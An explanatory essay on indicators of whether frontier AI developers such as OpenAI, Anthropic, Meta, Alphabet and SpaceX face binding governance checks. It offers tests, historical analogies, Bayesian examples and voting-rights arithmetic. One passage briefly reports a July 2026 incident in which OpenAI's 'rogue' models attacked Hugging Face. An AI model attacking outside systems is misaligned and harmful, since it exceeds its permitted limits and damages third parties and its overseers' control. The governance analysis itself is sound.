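# Indicators of governance constraints on frontier AI developers

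## What it means for an AI developer to be constrained

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A governance constraint on such a company, or a check for short, is a person, body or rule outside management's control that can stop, change or penalise a decision management wants to make. Management means the chief executive and the senior staff who run the company day to day. Developers point to many checks, including boards, trusts, auditors, laws and published safety policies. Outsiders rarely see a check in action, so they have to judge it by indicators, which are observable signs that it exists or has force.

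Few companies develop frontier AI. On 3 December 2026, Trump administration officials met six companies to set dates under the White House's AI accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nvidia is better known for the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also build highly capable models, but none attended the meeting.

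### The decisions at stake

Five decisions by a developer matter enough to examine separately. The first is whether to train a more capable model, which means committing money, staff and computing power before anyone knows for certain what the model will be able to do. The second and third are whether to use the finished model internally and whether to release it to customers or the public. The fourth is whether to supply it to a military or another part of government. Such supply often has a separate contract, and the buyer is sometimes the same government that regulates the company. The fifth is whether to rewrite the company's own safety framework, which is its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides.

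Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved, but a company can use a new model to help build the next one. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own AI development, and similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. A company could reach that point with a model it hasn't released, so a check that begins at release would come too late.

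Whether a developer is constrained also depends on who can change its safety framework. If management can change the framework alone, it can make a forbidden release permissible without breaking any rule.

Three bills before the US Congress show how a check can cover one of a developer's decisions but not another. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none was law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would constrain training too. The FRONTIER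 Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Who can say no, and to what

A constraint on an AI developer has four parts: who can say no, which decision they can say no to, what information they have, and what effect their refusal has. The same company can face a firm check on one decision and none on another, so calling it "constrained" is not very informative unless those parts are specified.

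Events in the summer of 2026 provide an example. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI that set up a federal review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release and described developers' participation as voluntary (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out in August that the order also disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the administration's request, restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. By 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared a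 wide release, which ended a preview limited to about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

In this case, the Commerce Department could restrict who had access to a finished model. Its information came from the companies and its own testing, and the result was a withdrawal in Anthropic's case and a delay of about two weeks in OpenAI's. The review in the June order takes place before *public release*, so a developer that trained a stronger model and kept it for its own researchers would have nothing to submit. The check therefore constrained OpenAI's release that month but placed no new limit on its training.

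Any of the four parts can be missing. A body may hold a veto but learn only what management chooses to tell it. A regulator may know everything but only have the power to impose a fine, so management can still go ahead if it is willing to pay. Sometimes it is unclear who holds the power. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the company's share prospectus about who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

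### Why good intentions are not a check

The requirement that a check sit outside management's control follows an argument from republican political theory, a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to the Roman republic and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Frank Lovett and Philip Pettit, two of its best-known living exponents, hold in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it. Such an ability reduces the person's freedom even if nobody uses it.

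Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates this with a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will. A person can go through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control. Lovett and Pettit find the same structure in American slavery. The slave of a kindly master may have been better off than the slave of a cruel one, but was still subject to the master's will, because everything depended on the master remaining well disposed. Lovett and Pettit want protection that would hold even if the powerful party's wishes changed, however unlikely that is.

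In republican theory, power is arbitrary when its holder's own will is the only limit on it, even if its use is predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to predict his master's moods and so suffers less interference, but is no freer. The remedy on this view is to limit the master's power rather than improve his character.

Only part of this applies to companies. Pettit and Lovett write about people whose choices others can interfere with, and a developer that releases a risky model may endanger people without interfering with their choices in that sense. But the method still applies. An assessor supposes that management's wishes have changed, perhaps because a new chief executive has arrived or a rival has launched something better, and then looks for whatever would still stand in the way. Management's good intentions may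 be a good reason to expect good decisions this year, but they are not a check, because the assessor is supposing that they are gone.

Republican political theorists disagree about what kind of control makes power non-arbitrary. Lovett addresses the question in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds a procedural view, on which power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. He accepts that the rules might favour the powerful. In one of his examples, a dominant group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, and he still counts this as a reduction in arbitrary power. Pettit requires that the people subject to the power have a share in controlling it.

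On Lovett's account, a safety framework that an AI company wrote to suit itself could still limit arbitrary power, provided someone independent enforced it. On Pettit's account, the people affected by the company's decisions would need some say. A framework that management alone interprets, enforces and rewrites would not limit arbitrary power on either account. The definition of a governance constraint given above is closer to Lovett's account, because it requires control from outside management but doesn't specify whose.

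A check can itself be arbitrary. In September 2026 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but not released it. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers as unknown. The Center for American Progress objected that the president had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. By Lovett's standard this is a poor rule. It still constrains developers, and did so strongly in June, but officials can tighten or drop it as they please, so its strength in one month is weak evidence of its strength in the next.

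### The case for character

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Lebron and Melvin Rogers argue that republican theorists underrate the importance of character. Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Martin Delany, who wanted to change both the law and how white Americans regarded black people. He thinks external sanctions were necessary but could not by themselves repair a denial of people's worth.

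Character matters within a company because rules only constrain conduct that somebody detects, and an engineer who cares about safety may raise a worrying test result that no auditor would have known to ask for. It also matters among the people who operate the checks. Anthropic has a trust whose five members can choose most of the company's directors, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that picking the trust's members was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

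An assessor should record a company's internal culture, but separately from the checks that constrain the company. As long as management wants to behave well, a company with strong checks and a company with none can look identical from outside. An assessor who treats good conduct as proof of a check will be wrong when it matters most, which is when the leadership changes or caution starts to hurt the business.

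### Some company law

Many checks work through ordinary corporate governance. The board of directors has ultimate legal authority over the company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but it leaves daily decisions to management and relies on management for much of its information. Executives often sit on the board themselves.

Shareholders own the company, and those with voting shares elect directors and vote on major changes such as a merger. Votes need not match ownership, because a company can issue several classes of share with different rights. For example, if a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold 11 million special shares with ten votes each, the founders own just under 10% of the shares but have about 52% of the votes. If the founders also run the company, a shareholder vote hardly constrains them, because they can win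 it alone.

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. This status legally allows directors to turn down profit for the sake of the purpose, but does not specify when to do so. It also does not create a new body that could overrule management, because an ordinary board of directors does the balancing.

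### The kinds of check

The candidates fall into a few groups, which differ a good deal in how they could make a refusal stick.

- Owners and boards can replace the chief executive, or vote down a transaction.
- Special trusts and foundations stand above or beside the ordinary shareholders and choose some or all of the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one.
- Laws can forbid a decision, attach a penalty to it or oblige the company to report it. They need a regulator, prosecutor or court to enforce them.
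- External auditors compare a developer's claims or practices with stated criteria, using evidence the public cannot see. An auditor usually has no power to stop anything, and depends on someone else to act on the findings.
- Public ratings, in which outside groups score companies on safety or openness, work through reputation alone.
- Employees and business partners can withhold labour, money, computing power or custom. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days.

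Arrangements that companies announce together can belong to different groups, or to none. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The internal team may do useful work, but it is part of management's own organisation, so it is not a check in the sense used here. The auditor and the committee might be checks, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

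### The constraint and its indicator

Suppose a developer publishes a policy under which a safety committee reviews every major release. The policy is an indicator of a possible constraint, namely the committee's ability to stop a release that management wants. The same wording could describe a committee that can block a launch, one that only gives advice, or one whose members the chief executive can replace after a refusal.

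OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names but different powers. The Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker reports that the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit side, has explicit authority to halt a release. A published policy cannot establish whether a committee would use such a power against determined opposition.

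The opposite mistake is to assume that no check exists because none is publicly visible. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Governments can disclose just as little. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the administration had not finished the framework for reviewing the model, so outsiders had no rules to consult.

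## Tests that separate a binding constraint from a cosmetic one

A check is binding if it changes what the developer does when complying requires a sacrifice. It is cosmetic if it looks like a check but doesn't change those decisions. The sacrifice matters because any company will follow advice that it agrees with or can follow without giving anything up. An outsider therefore learns much more when a safety committee holds up a launch for two months while a competitor takes the customers than when it holds one up for a day to finish the paperwork.

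Seven questions help distinguish a binding constraint from a cosmetic one. An assessor can begin to answer most of them from charters, contracts and laws, but the question about use requires a record of past use. The question about durability depends on the override threshold, which is the share of votes, or the set of consents, needed to remove or rewrite a constraint.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
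| **Trigger:** must it act, or may it? | A stated event obliges the body to act, and someone other than management decides whether the event has happened. | The body acts only if it chooses to, or only once management agrees that the event has happened. |
| **Information:** does it see what it needs without management's permission? | The body can demand test results and question staff on its own authority. | The body sees what management decides to show it. |
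| **Authority:** can it stop a decision, or only advise? | The decision cannot go ahead without the body's agreement. | Management can listen to the objection and go ahead anyway. |
| **Independence:** who appoints, pays and removes its members? | People outside management's control do all three. | Management can pick the members, or replace them after a refusal. |
| **Consequence:** what does defying it cost? | Defiance would cost the company or its executives more than they stand to gain. | Management can defy the check and absorb the cost. |
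| **Durability:** who can abolish it, and by what override threshold? | Abolition needs the consent of people who have no interest in being rid of the check. | Management, or shareholders it controls, can abolish or rewrite the check alone. |
| **Use:** has it ever changed a decision at a cost? | Outsiders can identify a decision that management wanted, that the check changed, and that was expensive to change. | Management has had its way in every known conflict that mattered. |

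Failing one test can invalidate a pass on another. If the chief executive can dissolve a committee, its veto lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. Other failures matter less than they seem to. A body that only gives advice may still constrain a developer if its advice obliges a regulator to intervene, in which case the assessor should test the body and the regulator together.

Documents can establish a body's formal power, which is what they allow it to do. Its actual power is what it can do when opposed.

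### How a check comes loose from the decisions

An organisation can set up an office, staff it with sincere people and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this is common. Organisations adopt departments, rules and reporting lines partly because governments, professions and the public come to expect them, and not only to coordinate the work, as the usual theory of the time held. An organisation that meets these expectations gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures do anything useful.

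However, the expected rules are general, and following them strictly would often get in the way of specific tasks. The organisation therefore keeps the structure visible but departs from it in practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It also avoids measurements that would expose the gap. One of their examples is the hospital, which undertakes to treat patients rather than cure them and tries to ignore information about its cure rate.

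Decoupled organisations run on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. A searching inspection would imply doubt, so inspections become ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud, since staff often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. An assessor therefore can't tell from a safety team's obvious sincerity whether a check is binding or cosmetic.

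Decoupling is easier where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect every car, but legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. A safety committee is more like the school than the car factory, because outsiders cannot easily judge how much harm it has prevented.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how a similar gap develops between a law and the organisations it covers. The US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which discusses her 1992 article, employers therefore had to decide what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. They created anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. These looked like compliance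 but left managers much of their old freedom, and Edelman called them symbolic structures.

Her later work added that judges then began to treat such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers' own idea of compliance became part of what the law meant. This is most likely where the law is vague, nobody has a clear measure of outcomes, and lawyers and other professionals interpret the rules on the company's behalf. *Laurie Edelman*, an essay about her scholarship, warns against inferring compliance from the presence of ineffective symbolic structures.

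A company with a safety framework both writes the rule and interprets it. The highest danger level in OpenAI's framework is "critical". In July 2026, after OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) asked whether the models had reached that level. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading they had. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. Whoever was right, the trigger test is about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and a threshold has little force if the company can leave that open.

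Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that inspection can also become detached from the work it is meant to check. Auditors can seldom re-examine the work itself, so they examine the procedures, sign-offs and records the organisation uses to control it. The organisation learns to produce what auditors can check. The audit then confirms that these controls exist, and outsiders take this as confirmation that the work is sound. Power calls such audits rituals of verification. An auditor of an AI developer might confirm that it ran every test in its safety framework without asking whether those tests could detect the danger.

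Power (2024) responds to critics of the theory in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, pointing to his more recent model of the audit trail as a formative process, in which keeping the record helps to shape the organisation. If this is right, even a ritual audit can change how people work, though not necessarily in ways that improve safety.

### Promises that the ruler cannot rewrite

A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety promises has much the same problem as a seventeenth-century king who wanted lenders to trust him. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines why lenders distrusted the English Crown and what changed their minds. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several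 years and left the principal unpaid until 1628.

North and Weingast think that rulers have very seldom managed to earn trust just by always keeping their promises. A ruler who expects to borrow again has a reason to keep promises, but in a war that threatens the throne, money now matters more than future credit. An AI developer that believes it is about to lose a decisive race could reason the same way about its reputation for caution.

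North and Weingast's alternative is to take the choice away. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688 Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, and it then attached conditions to the Crown's power that correspond closely to six of the seven tests, all except use:

- The Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans (durability) and to spend money (authority).
- Parliament gained the right to audit what the government had spent (information).
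- Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure. Only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses could remove them (independence).
- Statutes earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king had less discretion each year over whether to pay (trigger).
- Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so the threat of removal was credible (consequence).

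Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now believed the government would pay. The king benefited too, because Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue for a major war against France. North and Weingast call an arrangement self-enforcing when the main parties all have reason to keep to it. By the same reasoning, a check on an AI developer will last longer if removing it would lose the developer something it values, such as a contract or cheap capital.

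The years before 1688 also show how a ruler can defeat a check without abolishing it. The Crown issued new charters to many boroughs, which let it disenfranchise much of the opposition. Those boroughs elected 104 members of Parliament in the mid-1680s, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that led the opposition. Parliament still had its formal powers, but the Crown had gone a long way towards choosing who would exercise them.

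Historians disagree about how much credit the revolution of 1688 deserves. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), reports the critics' view that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after it. Cox still thinks constitutional reform mattered, but he credits different reforms. The growth in debt is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

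The dispute does not undermine North and Weingast's basic point that a rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can readily revise it. If two AI developers published identical safety frameworks, but one developer's chief executive could amend its framework overnight while the other's needed an outside body's consent, only the second framework would pass the durability test.

### The tests applied to one committee

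When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee therefore initially failed the test of authority and was hardly independent of management.

Later in 2024 OpenAI reorganised its safety committee. Under the company's *Update on safety and security practices*, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman was no longer a member. The committee, along with the full board, gained authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It therefore passed the authority test for releases, but its authority didn't extend to training a model. It was doubtful whether the committee passed the information test, because the company's leadership would brief it on safety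 evaluations.

In 2025, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave Kolter the right to observe meetings of the for-profit company's board, on which he does not sit, and access to all safety-related information, according to the news agency UNB. The committee was still only partly independent, because its other three members also sat on OpenAI's board.

There is much less evidence of the committee using its powers. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI halted some internal activities involving a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose. The halt would count as a pass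 for the committee only if the committee, not management, made the decision.

American prosecutors ask similar questions when they decide how to treat a company after a crime. In its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the Justice Department has them ask who decides the pay, hiring and dismissal of compliance officers, and whether the company stopped, modified or more closely examined any specific deals because of compliance concerns. The department revised this guidance in September 2024, and the compliance firm NAVEX notes that it still begins with whether a programme is well designed and has the resources and power to function. A company has to name a specific deal to answer the question about deals, while a document is enough to answer the one about design.

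### How much an indicator is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much stronger the named deal is as evidence than the document. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 firms are under a binding constraint, so that an assessor who knows nothing else about a firm gives it a 30% chance of being constrained. Now suppose that 90% of the constrained firms have a published safety policy, and so do 70% of the unconstrained ones. That makes 270 constrained firms with a policy and 490 unconstrained firms with one. If the assessor learns that a particular firm has a policy, the chance that it is constrained is

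270 / (270 + 490) ≈ 36%.

The policy has moved the estimate by about six percentage points. Compare a costly decision that the check reversed. Suppose that outsiders can find one in 40% of constrained firms, and in 5% of unconstrained firms, where perhaps the company misdescribed what happened. That makes 120 constrained firms and 35 unconstrained ones, and the chance becomes

120 / (120 + 35) ≈ 77%.

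The reversal is much less common than the policy, even among constrained firms, but it is far better evidence of constraint. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between an indicator's frequency among constrained firms and its frequency among firms with no effective check. That ratio is about 1.3 for the policy and 8 for the reversal. An assessor who doesn't know the real frequencies can still ask how often a firm with no effective check would have each indicator. Indicators that are easy to produce will be common among such firms.

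In the same example, a firm without a published policy has only a 12.5% chance of being constrained, so the absence of a policy is more informative than its presence. For a firm with no known reversal, the chance falls only from 30% to about 21%, because most of the constrained firms have no known reversal either.

These values can change once firms know what assessors look for. A company can easily announce that its committee delayed a product that was not ready anyway. If firms learned to stage reversals like this, and 20% of the unconstrained ones had a reversal to show, finding one would raise the estimate to only 46%. The assessor therefore has to ask what the company gave up by reversing the decision and who wanted the original one.

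### The veto that nobody uses

A veto with no record of use is the hardest case for these tests. It may be ineffective, because management knows that the body holding it would never refuse, or that a refusal would be overturned or ignored. Or it may be so effective that management never brings a proposal the body would reject. The use test gives the same result in both cases.

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist writing in the 1930s, called the second possibility the rule of anticipated reactions. In a story he told, somebody asked Sir Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, how far public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could name only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced a change. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence, because officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to each move. They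 usually guessed right, so they seldom had to reverse course.

Friedrich applied this argument only where an observer can trace at least one reversed decision to the group. He then inferred that the group's influence probably extends well beyond that decision. If silence alone counted as evidence of influence, companies could use the argument to defend any idle committee.

The American president's veto is the best-studied example of a power that works mostly without being used. Congress often waters down a bill in advance to avoid a veto. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, or about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. A veto requires a disagreement and usually some miscalculation, typically because Congress is unsure what the president will accept.

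Cameron's account also allows for a third explanation of an unused veto, which is that the president already supports the bill. Likewise, a safety committee may have refused nothing because it has agreed with management about everything so far, in which case its strength is unknown.

The longer a committee goes without using its veto, the more suspicious its record becomes. A strong veto goes unused only as long as management correctly predicts how the committee will react. AI developers release models often, and test results can surprise everyone, so management should sometimes guess wrong. If a committee has reviewed many contentious releases over several years and never refused or changed one, the threat of a veto is an implausible explanation for that record.

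Even a rarely used veto normally leaves evidence, such as threats and concessions. President Obama vetoed only 12 bills in eight years, but Stuessy's Congressional Research Service report, *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020), found a veto threat in 48% of the written statements on legislation she examined from his administration, and in 24% of those from Bush's. Congress made some concessions in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's summary of Cameron's book on veto bargaining.

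Most of what a company's safety committee does is private, but an assessor can look for similar traces:

- **Proposals withdrawn or changed.** If management fears a committee, it will consult early and alter its plans. A dated draft from before the consultation, set beside the final plan, can reveal a concession. The change should be one that management had reason to resist, since people also improve their own plans.
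- **Minutes.** A working committee's minutes should contain objections, requests for more tests and management's replies. Quick approval of papers that arrive after the launch date is fixed suggests a dead veto. Minutes can be ceremonial too, so they are more convincing when they record something embarrassing.
- **Testimony.** Former executives can explain under oath why they never proposed something. "The committee would have refused" is direct evidence of anticipation, especially from a witness who resented it.
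- **Conflicts that became public.** A resignation or a lawsuit can reveal who gave way. Altman's quick return after OpenAI's board dismissed him shows that a power can be weak even though its holder has used it.

Another test is possible when a check lapses or the people who exercise it change. If management soon does something it had long put off, the old check was probably holding it back. As Cameron points out, the presidential veto can't be tested this way, because no American president has lacked it.

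Evidence of this kind can outweigh the lack of a known reversal. In the invented example, a firm with no known reversal had a 21% chance of being constrained. Suppose that 60% of the constrained firms in this group, and 10% of the others, have minutes showing that management withdrew a proposal it wanted because the committee objected. Finding such minutes would raise a firm's chance of being constrained to about 62%.

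Outsiders had no such evidence about OpenAI's committee when Kolter declined to discuss its record in November 2025. He cited confidentiality, which would keep the record hidden whether management feared the committee, ignored it or agreed with it. The fair result on the use test at that date is therefore "unknown", since a pass or a fail would be a guess.

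## Reading ownership and voting rights

Ownership is one of the easier checks to examine because a listed company must publish who holds its votes, while a safety committee can keep its record confidential. An assessor wants to know who could replace a company's leaders against their will, because a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss can ignore the owners' objections.

### The documents and the clauses

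For a company listed in the United States, the main documents are free on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. The charter sets out the rights of each class of share. The prospectus, which a company publishes when it sells shares to the public, describes those rights in plainer language. The proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists the largest holders and the proposals up for a vote. A short filing called an 8-K gives the vote counts a few days after the meeting.

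With these in hand, an assessor can work through five steps:

1. Count the votes. Multiply the number of shares in each class by the votes per share, then work out each large holder's percentage of the total.
2. Find out who elects the directors. If one class of share elects most of the board by itself, the overall percentages are misleading.
3. Read the rules on removal. Some companies let shareholders dismiss a director at any time, while others make them wait for the term to end or prove misconduct. Check who fills an empty seat, too.
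4. Look up the vote needed to amend the charter. This is the override threshold for every other right in it.
5. Check when special shares expire. They may lose their extra votes on a fixed date, when the founder dies or leaves, when the founder's stake falls below a minimum, or only when the holder sells them.

A fund manager can drop off a company's list of large shareholders for reasons other than selling shares. Vanguard dropped off Meta's list in 2026 because it now reports its subsidiaries' holdings separately.

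Private companies disclose much less than listed ones. Anyone can buy a copy of a private company's charter from the state of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, but the shareholder list and investor agreements stay private. These agreements might give one investor a veto over a sale of the company or require another to vote with the founder. Listed companies have to disclose their important agreements, though sometimes with passages blacked out.

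### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Suppose a founder holds a fraction *s* of all the shares in a company. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and everybody else's carries one. The founder's share of the votes is

10s / (10s + 1 − s).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. A founder who holds a fraction *s* of the shares has a majority whenever 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

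Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs for control. If a fraction *n* of all shares is non-voting and the founder holds all the ten-vote shares, the founder needs just over (1 − n)/11 of all shares for a majority of the votes. When 45% of shares are non-voting, as at Alphabet, the threshold is 5%.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta is close to a textbook case of founder control through dual-class shares. On 1 April 2026, it had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, controlled 99.8% of Class B, which gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the shares. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so he could sell nearly a third of his stake before losing his voting majority.

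Replacing Meta's leadership would take time even after Class B shares fell below half the votes. Shareholders now elect every director each year, but at that point the board would automatically split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and only the board could fill vacancies. An outsider who won every board election would still need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

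Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. On 6 April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1%. Page and Brin can together elect the whole board, and shareholders can remove directors with or without cause, so the two could force Pichai out if they agreed. This makes them a possible check on management, which Zuckerberg cannot be. But they are only partly outside management, because they are also Alphabet employees, on salaries of $1 a year, and sit with Pichai on the board's executive committee.

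Alphabet can raise large sums with little effect on its founders' voting control. In June 2026 it offered about $18 billion of new shares, half of them non-voting. The ten-vote shares would carry 58.83% of the votes after the offering, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), compared with 58.9% in April.

SpaceX gives its founder the strongest control of the three. It acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Elon Musk is its chief executive and chairman. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk would choose most of the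 directors even if his overall share of the votes fell below half.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He held 93.6% of Class B shares before the listing, according to investingLive (2026). If these shares lose their extra votes when sold, as Alphabet's do, and the charter sets no minimum stake, he could sell more than 90% of his Class B shares and still outvote the other Class B holders. The expiry clause in step 5 therefore matters more at SpaceX than the headline 82%.

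### The controlled company

Nasdaq, where all three companies list their shares, classes firms like these as controlled companies, meaning that a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, an independent committee to set executives' pay, and independent directors to choose board candidates. It waives all three rules for controlled companies, but federal rules still require them to have an independent audit committee.

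SpaceX told investors it intended to use the exemptions. Meta qualifies for them too but has chosen not to use them. Of the 12 directors it nominated in 2026, 11 counted as independent. Page and Brin's combined majority does not put Alphabet in the category unless they formally declare that they act as a group.

Nasdaq considers a director independent if they have no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgement, regardless of who chose them. Zuckerberg's votes alone can elect or defeat any candidate for Meta's board, and the board could adopt the exemptions at any time, so Meta's independent majority does poorly on the durability test.

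Meta's audit and privacy committee, whose duties include overseeing compliance for generative AI products, has stronger protection. It must also meet independence requirements in Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, and Meta cannot drop those on its own. This protection comes from the regulator rather than from shareholders.

### Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers

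Microsoft has one class of common stock with one vote per share, and its largest shareholders are fund managers that each hold less than 10%. Shareholders elect the directors every year, so in principle they could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive, Satya Nadella. But this would require a very large number of them to coordinate, and the big index funds rarely start such campaigns.

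Mistral, a French developer, is private. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11% and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. Mistral's legal form lets its founders and investors distribute voting rights almost as they like. The company's articles of association are on a public register, but any shareholder agreement is not, so an outsider cannot tell who would win a dispute between the founders and their investors.

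DeepSeek is also private. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. In early 2025, press reports based on Chinese company records put Liang's stake at about 84%. With that stake, no other shareholder could outvote him, but a later funding round could have changed the figure, so an assessor should check the current company record.

Control of a board can depend on nomination rights as well as votes, as it does at Alibaba. The company's ordinary shares carry one vote each, and no founder has a majority. But the Alibaba Partnership, a group made up largely of senior managers, can nominate up to a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing the nomination right requires 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so holders of a few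 per cent of the shares could block the change.

The Chinese state can influence these companies with few shares or none. State investors sometimes take a stake of about 1%, known as a golden share, which can come with a board seat or a say over content. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to the internet regulator had taken a golden share in an Alibaba media subsidiary. This is not a stake in the parent company or its AI models. Chinese company law also requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. Outsiders do not know how much these organisations affect decisions about AI.

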